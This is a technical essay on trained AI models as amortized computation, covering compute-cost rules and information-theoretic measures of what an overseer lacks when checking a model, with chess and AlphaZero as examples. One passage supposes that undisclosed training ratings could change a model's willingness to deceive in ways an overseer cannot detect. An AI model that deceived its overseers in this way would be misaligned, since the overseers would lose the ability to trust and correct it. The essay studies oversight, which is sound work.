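# Trained models as amortized computation over public data

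## What amortized computation is, and the argument about overseers

Amortized computation is work done in advance and stored so that many later answers take little computation. The term comes from bookkeeping, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over years of use. Trained AI models fit this description well, since a developer may use months of computing time to produce a model that then answers in seconds. Much of what goes into training is public, including the rules of chess, published laboratory measurements, and a large part of the text on the web. A person who has to judge the model's answers may therefore be able to reach the same conclusions from materials available to her, given enough computing time. But the model may also contain information that she could not derive from those materials with any amount of computation.

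Until cheap electronic calculators arrived in the 1970s, the everyday example of amortized computation was the printed table of logarithms. The logarithm of a product equals the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so a navigator with a table could replace a long multiplication with two look-ups, an addition and one more look-up in reverse. Producing the table took far more work. *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (Roegel, 2011) reconstructs one of the most ambitious attempts, which Gaspard de Prony directed in Paris between 1793 and about 1796. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group calculated starting values, and perhaps twenty human computers filled in the rest by addition and subtraction. Roegel estimates the labour at roughly 8,000 person-days, assuming 400,000 values, two independent computations of each, and 100 correct results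 per person per day. The printer never finished the job, so the tables never saved enough work to make up for the labour of producing them.

A printed table of logarithms saved its buyer the work of calculating them. Every entry followed from the definition of a logarithm, so a buyer who understood logarithms could recompute any entry that looked wrong without redoing the others.

### Searching afresh and answering from a learned map

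The technical use of "amortized" comes from research on probabilistic inference, which means working out how likely something is given some evidence. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, described algorithms that do heavy computation upfront so that a wide range of later queries run fast. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, pointed out that most inference algorithms are "memoryless", meaning that they process each query from scratch, so the same question takes as much computation the second time as the first. Amortized inference instead stores earlier results and reuses them for related queries.

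They also looked for the effect in people. In their first experiment, 146 participants guessed which officers in a military hierarchy would defect, given that an officer defects with probability 0.7 if the superior does and 0.3 if not. One question contained a simpler one as a step. When the simpler question came first, a participant's answer to it predicted the answer to the harder one (a modest correlation of 0.28), but when it came afterwards the correlation disappeared. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question faster if they had already seen the simpler one. The drawback of reusing a stored result is that any mistake in it passes into every answer that draws on it.

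*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) gives a more general definition. Suppose that each question x poses the problem of finding the y that minimizes f(y; x), and call the solution y\*(x). A conventional solver searches for y\*(x) separately for each x. An amortized method instead trains a model ŷ(x) on many different x to map each question directly to an approximate solution. In the fully amortized version, the model doesn't use f after training. Amortized methods can be much faster. In one of Amos's examples, which involves a small network for images of handwritten digits, the trained model handles 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

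Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* brought this distinction into discussions of AI safety. Direct optimization runs a new search for each question, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of moves and countermoves from the current position. Amortized optimization learns a function from questions to answers and then applies it. Even with unlimited computing power, an amortized optimizer would reach only the best estimate its training data support, whereas a direct optimizer would find the best solution.

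Most real systems combine amortized and direct optimization. AlphaGo, the Go program, used learned judgements of positions to guide a search, and Millidge counts a language model's written-out reasoning as a basic kind of direct optimization. The language model example has become more important since then, because current models often reason at length before they answer.

Chess provides an unusually clear example of a network learning to predict the results of search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took ten million human games and had Stockfish 16, a very strong search-based engine, evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and took the equivalent of about 8,864 days on a single processor. They then trained a neural network to predict the evaluations. The network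 does not search through sequences of moves, yet it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorization cannot explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training set. The network still fell short of Stockfish on a set of chess puzzles, solving 95.4% of them, while Stockfish solved 99.8% at the setting that produced the data.

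Somebody who distrusts one of the network's moves can check it without repeating the 8,864 days. A position has about 30 legal moves, so Stockfish can redo the evaluation behind that choice in a second and a half. This is possible because chess has a direct method that works one question at a time, like the formula for a logarithm. Nobody has such a method for most of the questions a language model can answer.

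### What training and answering cost

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights, also called parameters. Training a language model begins with random weights. The training program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the network predict each next token from the ones before. It measures the error, works backwards through the network to find how much each weight contributed, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The weights store everything the model has learned. Inference is the later use of the network, which runs the arithmetic forwards on input tokens to produce a new token, without changing the weights.

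Two rules of thumb give the cost, in floating-point operations or FLOP (one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication). Both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so running a network of N parameters forwards costs about 2N FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much again, 4N. Hence:

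- training on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D FLOP;
- generating text takes about 2 × N FLOP per token.

Training a model with a hundred billion parameters (N = 10¹¹) on ten trillion tokens (D = 10¹³) takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6×10²⁴ FLOP. Generating an answer of 1,000 tokens, about 750 English words, takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 10³ = 2×10¹⁴ FLOP. The model would have to write thirty billion (3×10¹⁰) such answers to use as much computation as its training did.

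That ratio does not depend on the size of the model. For an answer of n tokens, it is 6ND/(2Nn) = 3D/n, where D is the number of training tokens. The same formula applies to the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, which processed roughly 3×10¹² tokens in training and needs about 2,400 tokens to evaluate the 30 moves of a typical position. This gives a ratio near four billion.

Both rules are approximations, but they have stayed in use. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) relies on both, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still starts from the factor of 6 while adding terms for the length of the text and the size of the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left out the length term because it was small in the models they studied, but it grows with the number of tokens in view. By their formula, it increases the forward computation by a fraction equal to the number of tokens in view divided by twelve times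 the network's width (the count of numbers that represent each token inside it). With a width of 10,000, the computation per token doubles once the model has 120,000 tokens in view. Some large models also send each token through only part of their weights, so the full parameter count overstates their computation. For these models, *LLMCarbon* (2023) uses the size of the smaller, dense model on which the large one builds.

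Long reasoning changes the ratio more than any of this. A model that writes a million tokens before answering uses a thousand times more computation than in the example, and the ratio falls to thirty million, which is still very large. *A Statistical Assessment of Amortized Inference Under Signal-to-Noise Variation and Distribution Shift* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) illustrates amortization with a language model because training BLOOM, an open model, consumed an estimated 433 megawatt-hours, while the finished model can write text on a single graphics processor.

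### The overseer, and the argument to test

An overseer here is the person, team or weaker AI system that must judge a model's outputs and decide whether to rely on them. Examples include an engineer reviewing code and a small trusted model that screens the work of a larger one. The overseer's difficulty differs across three kinds of system.

The first is a chess program like AlphaZero, which learns by playing against itself. Its creators gave it the rules but no human games. Everything it has learned about good play follows from a page of rules that the overseer also has.

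AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It learned from shapes that laboratories had determined by experiment and deposited in a public archive. The overseer can download the archive but could not have worked out its contents by reasoning alone.

The third is a large language model, which first learns from trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the public web. It may state a conclusion that several documents together imply but no single one contains. Developers then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers and on other material they don't release.

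A short argument says that in all three cases the overseer is in the position of the person who bought the table of logarithms:

1. The training data, the code and the random choices in the training run fix the model's weights.
2. Those inputs are public.
3. The overseer could repeat the computation, given enough of it.

Therefore the overseer lacks only computation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any doubt has to be about whether the premises are true. If they are, the weights are the result of a calculation that the overseer could carry out with materials already in hand. The model's answers then follow from the weights, the question and any random draws used to pick the words.

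Premise 1 is close to true by construction, since a training run is a computer program and the weights are its output. But it is true only if "data" includes everything that went into training, including every human rating and every example an engineer wrote by hand. This broad reading of "data" makes the second premise harder to satisfy. Random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, change the final weights, but the overseer cares about conclusions, so a rerun that reached the same conclusions with different weights would be enough.

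Premise 2 is the most likely to be false. "Public" has to mean that the overseer can obtain the material today, not just that someone once published it, because web pages vanish and archives close. The chess program easily meets this condition, but the language model may not, because it relies on private ratings and unpublished methods.

The word "enough" makes premise 3 true in principle for any finite computation, but for most overseers it is true only in principle. A machine that performed 10¹² operations per second would need about 190,000 years for the 6×10²⁴ FLOP of the worked example. Even an overseer who could repeat the run would not understand the model as a result, because they would only have a second set of weights that was as hard to read as the first.

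Two terms make the conclusion precise. The overseer faces a computation gap where it could work something out from its own data, but not within its budget. It faces an information gap where it could not work the thing out from its own data even with unlimited computation. (Information theory and complexity theory have several ways of measuring each.)

An experiment by Shreshtth and colleagues shows that amortization can produce an information gap as well as a computation gap. They generated many small statistical problems, each with 20 unknown coefficients to estimate from only 10 to 30 noisy observations. The solvers were not told that every problem drew its coefficients from the same five possible sets. Ordinary least squares, working on each problem alone, had an average squared error of about 146,000. A neural network trained on many such problems had an error of 0.35. When a problem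 has fewer observations than unknowns, its data do not determine the answer, however long one computes, and the network had learned the missing information from the other problems. An overseer who had only the one problem would therefore face an information gap. If the same overseer had the whole training set, only a computation gap would remain.

Computation gaps and information gaps need different remedies. Money or a better algorithm can close a computation gap. Prony's method, for example, turned most of the work on logarithms into additions that people with little mathematics could do. A proof can also close the gap, since reading a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. An information gap closes only if someone discloses what went into the model or observes the world again, by repeating the laboratory measurement or asking new people for their ratings. Buying processors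 for auditors will therefore help a regulator very little if what the auditors lack is ratings that the developer never released.

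## How to measure what a reader lacks

Suppose a developer gives an overseer a 100-megabyte (MB) file containing 50 million weights of two bytes each. A deterministic 1 MB program trained the weights on a billion tokens of public text. Training took 3×10¹⁷ FLOP, or about three and a half days on a machine that performs 10¹² operations per second. The overseer has the program and the text, so she could make the file herself. The file therefore gives her no information she lacked, but it saves her three and a half days of computing.

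Researchers quantify what such a file gives its reader in several ways. The results differ enormously, mainly because each measure is based on a different assumption about how much computing the reader can do.

### A reader with unlimited computation

Claude Shannon's information theory, which dates from 1948, starts with a random source whose probabilities the reader knows. Learning that an outcome x occurred provides log 1/P(x) bits, where P(x) is its probability and the logarithm has base 2, so an outcome with a one-in-eight chance provides three bits. The entropy of the source is the average over its outcomes:

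H(X) = E[log 1/P(X)]

Entropy is a lower bound on the average number of bits needed to record an outcome. It is one bit for a toss of a fair coin and zero for a toss of a two-headed coin. The conditional entropy H(W|D) is the uncertainty about W that remains for someone who has D. If a known deterministic program computes W from D, then H(W|D) = 0, so the overseer lacks nothing by this measure.

A related result, the data processing inequality, concerns what a computation can reveal about the world. The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Let S be the part of the world that the data describe, D the data, and W the weights that a developer trains on D alone. Then

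I(S;W) ≤ I(S;D)

Training can lose information about S but cannot add any. This is true even if the training program makes random choices, because those choices are independent of S. For example, if the archive contains no information about how a coin landed last year, training on the archive will not reveal the result.

Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object, such as a weight file, whereas entropy is defined for a source. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* explains this contrast. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A million zeros have a very low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity near a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list will print them. The choice of programming language changes K by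 at most a constant c that doesn't depend on x.

The conditional version, K(w|d), is the length of the shortest program that prints the weights w when it receives the data d as input. Anyone who has the training code can put an upper limit on it. Take the code, attach a record of every random choice in the run, and add a few instructions to start it. The result is a program that reads d and prints w. It may not be the shortest such program, but the shortest cannot be longer, so

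K(w|d) ≤ length of training code + length of random choices + c

In the example, the code takes up 8 million bits and the file takes up 800 million. At least 99% of the file is therefore redundant for a reader who has the text and unlimited time. If she also has the code, she only needs the instruction to run it.

The record of random choices is usually tiny, because most programs generate all their "random" numbers from a seed of about 64 bits. If a developer shuffled a million training examples using physical noise instead, recording which of the 1,000,000! possible orders came up would take about 18.5 million bits, or 2.3 MB. Kolmogorov complexity includes all of those bits, although they contain no information about the world and another shuffle would probably have worked as well.

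A more serious difficulty is that nobody can compute K. Anyone can establish an upper limit by producing a program, but lower limits are much harder to prove. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that for any formal system there is a number L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above L, even though nearly all strings do. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that L is often no more than a few thousand, while large AI models store terabytes. An overseer with the right program can therefore show that a weight file adds little to public data, but she cannot show from the file alone that it adds a lot. For that, she needs to know what went into the training.

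Finzi and colleagues also describe cases where it is misleading to assume a reader with unlimited computation. AlphaZero's weights take up megabytes, but they contain almost no information by Shannon's or Kolmogorov's measure, because its only inputs, the rules of chess and the training algorithm, are short. The same reasoning applies to mathematics, where every theorem follows from axioms that fit on a page.

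The problem remains if a measure lets the reader make deductions but ignores the computation they require. IBM Research's *What happens when information theory accounts for reasoning?* describes a model by Luis Lastras and colleagues in which the sender can leave out whatever the receiver can infer. A quantity called logical semantic entropy sets the limit on how short the messages can be. The model doesn't count the computation needed for inference, so a receiver who had the axioms of arithmetic would need no message about any theorem that follows from them.

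### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1988 that the value of a message lies in what the receiver could have worked out alone, but only with great effort, rather than in its unpredictable part or its obvious repetitions. One of his examples was an astronomical almanac, which contains no more information than the equations of motion and the starting positions of the planets, but saves its owner from calculating where they will be. In *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) used the phrase "irony of inscrutability" for having information but too little computing power to benefit from it.

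Bennett's logical depth is roughly the time a computer needs to produce an object from a near-shortest description. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, Bennett (2012) defines it exactly: an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits.

The second parameter, significance, is needed because a program can always print a file quickly by quoting it. For the weight file, a quoting program is about 800 million bits long, while the training program, given the text, produces the same file with 8 million. The quoting program is therefore compressible by about 792 million bits. Bennett treats a program as a hypothesis about how the object came about, so those 792 million bits are coincidences that the hypothesis leaves unexplained. If quoting were the only fast alternative to training,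 the file would be 3×10¹⁷ steps deep with that much significance. In practice, ordinary compression software could shrink the weights a little, which would lower the significance but leave most of it.

Random and trivial objects are both shallow because their shortest programs run quickly. For a string of coin tosses, that program just quotes the string, and for a string of zeros, it is a short loop. Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, suggests the second million digits of pi as a likelier candidate for depth, though nobody had proved at the time that they are deep. The digits look random and a short program produces them, but the only known short programs have to calculate pi first.

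Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. A deep object can still be copied quickly, because its depth exists before the copying begins. One bacterium in a flask of nutrient quickly becomes millions, and a weight file takes seconds to duplicate.

Relative depth is the useful version of logical depth for an overseer. An object y is deep relative to x if every near-shortest program that computes y from x runs slowly. The weights are probably deep relative to the public text, and the answers to many questions are shallow relative to the weights. Bennett calls such an object "wise", meaning that it is deep and makes a large family of other deep objects quick to compute. Before anyone runs them, the training program and its data are what he calls "ambitious", because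 they determine a long computation but contain no evidence that anyone has carried it out.

Juedes, Lathrop and Lutz, in *Computational Depth and Reducibility*, analyze an extreme case of a useful object that contains little information. The object is a sequence with one digit for each computer program in a numbered list. The digit is 1 if the program eventually stops when given its own number as input, and 0 if it runs forever. The first n digits contain only about log n bits of information. A reader who knows how many of the first million programs stop, a number that takes 20 bits to state, can run them all until that many have stopped, and then she knows that the others never will. The wait may be longer than any computable function of n. But someone who already has the sequence can use it to answer any question that a computer can settle at all, in time that grows only as a power of the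 question's length.

A random sequence has far more information, n bits in its first n digits, but is far less useful. It speeds up only problems that a fast algorithm with access to coin tosses could already solve. Juedes and colleagues proved that an infinite sequence must be deep if it helps solve a non-negligible share of computable problems within a computable time limit. This supports Bennett's view that such a sequence is useful because of the computation stored in it.

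Depth is hard to apply to a weight file. The training time is the running time of one program, and a faster program of about the same length might exist. If somebody found one that produced the same weights in an hour, the file's depth would be an hour, regardless of how long the original training took. Bennett concedes that proving an object deep can take exponential effort and that nobody can prove an object shallow, since that would require knowing the length of its shortest description. Depth also concerns the exact string of bits, but the overseer cares more about the conclusions.

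Jukic goes further in a blog post that applies logical depth to neural networks, concluding that fully interpreting a network would take at least as much computation as training it. The post presents depth as a loose mental model, and the slow growth law does not support the conclusion. The law rules out computing a deep object quickly from a shallow one. But someone interpreting a network starts with the weights, which are already deep, and the law sets no minimum on the work of getting from them to an explanation.

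### Knowledge in the cryptographic sense

Cryptographers came to the question because they wanted to prove a statement to someone without revealing anything else, which required them to define "anything else". For example, the usual way to prove that a road network has a tour visiting every town once is to show the tour, which reveals much more than that one exists.

Earlier formal theories of knowledge assumed that everyone has infinite computing power and so knows every logical consequence of what they have been told. In those theories, knowledge meant having witnessed something that others had not, such as the result of a coin toss. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) instead defined knowledge as depending on the receiver's computing resources and concerning objects that are open to everybody. They compared this to physics,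 where scientists with limited resources study nature, which is public.

Under this definition, a message conveys knowledge if it contains the result of a computation the receiver could not feasibly perform. "Feasible" here means in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A list of n random bits provides n bits of information but no knowledge, because the receiver could have generated random bits herself by tossing coins.

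The amount of knowledge depends on how well the receiver could have imitated the conversation on her own. Suppose that a polynomial-time program, working without the sender, writes imitation transcripts. The sender conveys at most f bits of knowledge if some such program does so well that no polynomial-time test can tell imitation from reality with an advantage above

1 − 1/2^f

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a reporter deciding whether to call a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could invent the whole conversation alone, the call is pointless. If the invented conversation would match an honest one with probability 1/4, the advantage is at most 3/4 and the officer can convey at most two bits.

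One of their protocols also shows how much depends on what the receiver asks. A number is a quadratic residue modulo m if it leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when divided by m. In 1985 nobody had a fast way to recognize residues without knowing the prime factors of m. A powerful prover wants to convince a verifier that x is not a residue. The verifier picks random numbers r and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to send the remainder of r² or x·r². If x is not a residue, every r² is a residue and every x·r² is not, so the prover can report all the coin tosses correctly. If x is a residue, the prover cannot tell the two kinds of number apart and can only guess.

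The verifier becomes convinced about x but learns nothing else, because she already knew the results of her own coin flips. If she cheated by sending numbers whose status she did not know, she could get answers she was unable to compute. Similarly, an overseer who tests a model on problems she has already solved gains evidence about the model but no new solutions.

Taken literally, the definition has the odd implication that the weight file gives no knowledge to a receiver who can run any polynomial-time computation. Training takes about 6ND operations, which is polynomial in N and D, so she could have trained the model herself. Goldwasser and colleagues say that their definitions work with other time limits, and the natural limit for an overseer is her actual computing budget. An overseer who can compute for a week gains no knowledge from the file, but if she can compute for only an hour,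 almost everything in it may be knowledge.

### Structure that a limited observer can learn

A weight file could be mostly noise even if reproducing it would take more compute than the overseer has. Epiplexity, which Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, divides a dataset into the part that an observer with limited computing time can learn and the part that looks random to that observer.

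It builds on an older idea, the two-part code. To transmit a large dataset in as few bits as possible, the sender first sends a model of its regularities, then the details the model does not predict. For a long text, the first part might cover spelling and grammar, and the second would specify the actual sentences. A more elaborate model lengthens the first part and shortens the second, and the best model minimizes the total length.

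Finzi and colleagues add a time limit T. Let X be the dataset, viewed as a random variable, and let |P| be the length of a program P that assigns probabilities to datasets. Among the programs that run within T, let P\* be the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P\*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the average number of bits still needed to describe X once the observer has P\*. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best model of them is one line long. An alternating string of zeros and ones has very little of either.

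Pseudorandom generators show why the time limit matters. Such a generator is a fast program that stretches a seed of k random bits into a much longer string of n bits, which no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses except with a negligible advantage ε. The Shannon entropy of the output is only k, since the seed determines all of it. For a polynomial-time observer without the seed, Finzi and colleagues proved that the time-bounded entropy is greater than n − 2 − nε and the epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. With a 256-bit seed and a million-bit output, a reader with unlimited time would count 256 bits of information, while a time-limited reader would find about a million bits of randomness and almost nothing to learn. Any fast model that compressed the output noticeably could be used to distinguish it from coin tosses, which is impossible by the definition of the generator.

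The theorem applies only if such generators exist, and they exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse for nearly all inputs. Much of cryptography depends on one-way functions, but no one has proved that they exist. A second theorem, under the same assumption, shows that some datasets have substantial epiplexity, but the amount it guarantees grows only with the logarithm of n, which is about 20 for a million bits. Finzi and colleagues estimate much larger amounts for natural data, so the case that epiplexity captures something important rests more on experiments than on proof.

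Finzi and colleagues tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, that update by a fixed rule based on each cell and its two neighbours. They ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produces a simple repeating pattern, and the models learned it almost immediately. They made no progress on rule 30, but on rule 54 they kept improving as training continued, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three generating programs are nearly identical in length and take the same amount of computation, so one could not have used either measure to predict which rule gives a model something to learn.

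More computing power can also reduce the amount of structure that an observer needs. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared two models. One predicted the last row directly and had to learn an increasing number of approximate regularities, such as how moving patterns collide. The other wrote out the intermediate rows. Above a certain level of computing power, the second model became the better choice and the estimated epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because the model had learned the short rule itself and was applying it step by step. An overseer with little computing power may therefore need a large body of learned shortcuts that one with more could replace by running the rule.

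Measuring epiplexity exactly would require searching through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate it from training runs. The simpler of their two methods uses the loss curve, which shows the average number of bits the model needs to encode each new token as training proceeds. The area between the curve and its final level estimates how much structure the model learned. Suppose the 100 MB model needed an average of 0.2 more bits per token during training than at the end. Over a billion tokens, this comes to 200 million bits, or 25 MB, so about a quarter of the file's size would be learned structure. This method is not rigorous, and its estimates are usually several times higher than those of the second method. The second method trains a student model on text from a teacher model and adds up the differences between their predictions, which makes it 2 to 10 times slower.

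With the more rigorous method, web text had the most epiplexity of three datasets, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as exact pixel values. In all three datasets, structure was a tiny fraction of the total information.

Epiplexity measures how much an observer can learn, but not what the learning is useful for. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model can extract a great deal of structure that doesn't help with a given task. An overseer can't tell from a total in megabytes whether a model has learned something about a particular subject, such as toxic chemicals.

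### Advice, and precomputation that nobody counts

The definition of epiplexity limits how long P\* may run but not how long it takes to find P\*. Complexity theorists use the word "advice" for a helpful string that may depend on the type or size of problem but not on the particular question, and whose preparation does not count towards the running time. Trained weights are advice in this sense. The practical estimates of Finzi and colleagues are stricter than their definition, because the time limit in the estimates includes replaying the training run, though not the search for good settings.

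Ignoring the work needed to find advice leads to strange conclusions, most clearly in cryptography. A hash function turns a string of any length into a short fingerprint of n bits. Engineers want it to be infeasible to find a collision, meaning two different strings with the same fingerprint. Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that no hash function meets the obvious definition of this requirement, which is that no efficient program outputs a collision. There are more strings of length up to n than there are fingerprints, so two of them must share one. A short, fast program that prints those two strings therefore exists, but the hash function is protected because nobody knows which program it is.

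The hash function SHA-1 illustrates the difference. When Rogaway wrote, nobody had found a collision for it. In 2017 a team from Google and the research institute CWI Amsterdam published one, after about 9×10¹⁸ evaluations of the function. A program that prints the two colliding strings runs in a fraction of a second, and it had been mathematically possible since SHA-1 was designed.

A proof that some small, fast program can answer all of an overseer's questions would not help her until somebody found the program. Similarly, any finished 100 MB weight file was already one of the 2^800,000,000 possible files of that size before the developer trained anything. The same problem arises when the formal definition of cryptographic knowledge is applied to a single file. The definition depends on whether a fast program exists that could have produced the message, and for one fixed file such a program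 always exists, because it can simply contain the file. Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by requiring one program to handle infinitely many inputs, but an overseer judging a single model has no such family of inputs.

Rogaway saw no way to define what humanity knows, and proposed changing the form of the theorems instead. The traditional form is "if an attack on the protocol exists, then a method of finding collisions exists", which is true but uninformative, because such a method always exists. The improved form gives an explicit procedure for converting any attack on the protocol into a collision, so nobody can know how to break the protocol without also knowing how to find collisions.

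*Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2013) shows how much computation can go uncounted. Cryptographers commonly assume that breaking the AES-128 cipher, which has 128-bit keys, takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. The standard definitions cover only the operations needed to run an attack, not those needed to find it, so the assumption means that no attack with a high chance of success runs in much less time. Bernstein and Lange gave strong evidence that such attacks do exist, for AES-128 and three other widely used systems. They also told users not to worry, because finding the attacks would take far more than 2¹²⁸ operations.

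Their introductory example takes the AES encryptions of 0 and 1 under an unknown key, adds a fixed string s, hashes everything, and uses the first bit of the hash. Over all possible keys, this bit is 1 slightly more or less than half the time, so it weakly distinguishes AES from a truly random scrambling. How well it does so depends on s. By their formula, a random s gives an advantage of at least δ/2¹²⁸ with probability about exp(−δ²/2¹²⁷). An advantage of 2⁻⁶⁰ requires δ = 2⁶⁸, so the probability is about exp(−512), or roughly one in 2⁷⁴⁰. Some string of about 740 bits, which would fit in two lines of print, should therefore achieve this advantage, but finding it would mean trying something like 2⁷⁴⁰ candidates.

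The discrete logarithm problem, on which the elliptic curve P-256 relies for its security, is closer to ordinary amortization. The attacker sees the result of repeating an operation x times and has to recover x. Conventional methods take about 2¹²⁸ steps. With a stored table of about 2⁸⁵ entries, an attacker could solve each new instance in about 2⁸⁵ steps, but preparing the table would take around 2¹⁷⁰. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kogan (2017), in *The Discrete-Logarithm Problem with Preprocessing*, proved that no general-purpose method can do much better. If a method stores S bits in advance, takes T steps per answer and always succeeds in a group of N elements, then S × T² must be at least about N. For P-256, N is about 2²⁵⁶, and the table comes close to the limit. Results like this are valuable because they set a minimum number of steps per answer for a given amount of stored data, however much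 work went into the preparation. Nobody has a comparable result for the questions that people ask language models.

Cryptographers disagree about how to treat free advice. In *Another look at non-uniformity*, Koblitz and Menezes (2013) argue that security proofs intended for practice should not allow it. Bernstein and Lange recommend counting the size of the hardware as well as the running time, and making the definition require that somebody be able to construct the attack. Finzi and colleagues, however, define their pseudorandom generators to withstand observers with free advice.

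A cryptographer can cautiously assume that attackers have every conceivable table, because a system that resists such attackers will also resist real ones. Assuming the same of an overseer is reckless, because an overseer with access to every useful string would have no computation gap at all. Those strings could include the model's weights or a list of its mistakes. Any estimate of what she can do has to include the computation needed to find her methods as well as to run them.

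### One weight file under five measures

The table applies each measure to the 100 MB file, for an overseer who has the public text. The epiplexity figure comes from the imagined loss curve above and measures the structure the model absorbed from the text.

| Measure | Result for the 100 MB file | Main weakness for an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shannon entropy | Zero, if she also knows the program | The result would be the same for a run of a second or a century |
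| Conditional Kolmogorov complexity | At most about 1 MB, or a few bytes if she also has the program | Running time has no effect on it, and nobody can compute it |
| Logical depth, relative to the text | Probably about 3×10¹⁷ steps | A faster program of similar length may exist |
| Cryptographic knowledge | None with a budget of a week, possibly most of the file with an hour | It needs a realistic budget, and a program with the file written into it defeats the formal definition |
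| Epiplexity | About 25 MB | It doesn't separate relevant structure from irrelevant, and finding the best program is free |

Time-bounded description length, S_T + H_T, can also express the computation gap in bits when applied to the file itself. If the overseer's time limit covers the training run, the shortest description she can use is at most about 1 MB, because she can use the program as the description and run it. If her limit is an hour, the shortest usable description may be nearly the whole 100 MB. The difference of up to 99 MB is due entirely to computation, because she has the same text in both cases.

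Kolmogorov complexity is the best guide to the information gap, provided d is the data the overseer can obtain. Suppose the developer had also used 10 MB of private ratings that were random, as far as anybody could tell from the public text. The upper bound on K(w|d) would rise from 1 MB to 11 MB. Training time and logical depth would barely change, but the overseer could no longer reproduce the file with any amount of computing. Those 10 MB might have altered the model's tone or its willingness to deceive, and she couldn't determine which from any of the five measures.

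## Game programs trained by self-play

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without private ratings or human games, and within hours it played better than the strongest conventional engine of the time. Because it learned without such data, its network should contain only stored computation if any trained network does.

### How AlphaZero learns from the rules

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position and returns a probability p for each possible move, along with an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Its weights are random at first, so both outputs are useless. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the loop that improves them:

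1. From the current position, the search runs 800 simulations. Each one follows a line of play, favouring moves that have a high probability from the network, a good average value so far and few earlier visits. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the search credits that value to every move along the way. If the line ends in checkmate or a draw, the rules supply the value instead.
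2. The program works out what share of the simulations went through each move. These shares, π, are usually better than the network's own probabilities, because they reflect what happens several moves later.
3. The program picks a move at random in proportion to π, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends. The rules give the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training shifts the weights so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.
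5. The updated network plays the next games.

Step 4 minimizes the quantity

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

θ stands for the weights. The first term grows when the network's prediction of the result is wrong, and the second grows when its move probabilities differ from the search's. The last term, scaled by a small constant c, penalizes large weights.

Suppose the network gives a knight sacrifice a probability of 5%, but the search finds that the sacrifice wins the queen four moves later and uses 480 of its 800 simulations, or 60%, on that move. Training then moves the network's probability from 5% towards 60%. When a similar position comes up again, the network gives the sacrifice a higher probability from the start, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

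*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) provides evidence that look-ahead moves into the weights in this way. The researchers trained simple linear models, called probes, to predict chess concepts from the numbers inside the network. One concept was whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. The probes predicted this more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned to look at least one move ahead without the search.

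The positions of the pieces determine whether there is a threat of checkmate, so no layer adds information about it in Shannon's sense. The study describes the layers as making information available to a reader with limited computing power, here the probe. A reader with unlimited computing power could follow every line of play to the end of the game and would not need ideas such as king safety.

Most of the computation goes into the searches. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess during training. If the average game lasted 100 moves, counting each player's moves separately, the searches ran the network about 3.5 trillion times. The 700,000 training steps, each on 4,096 positions, took as much computation as about 9 billion runs. The 6ND rule covers only the training steps, so it would miss more than 99% of the computation.

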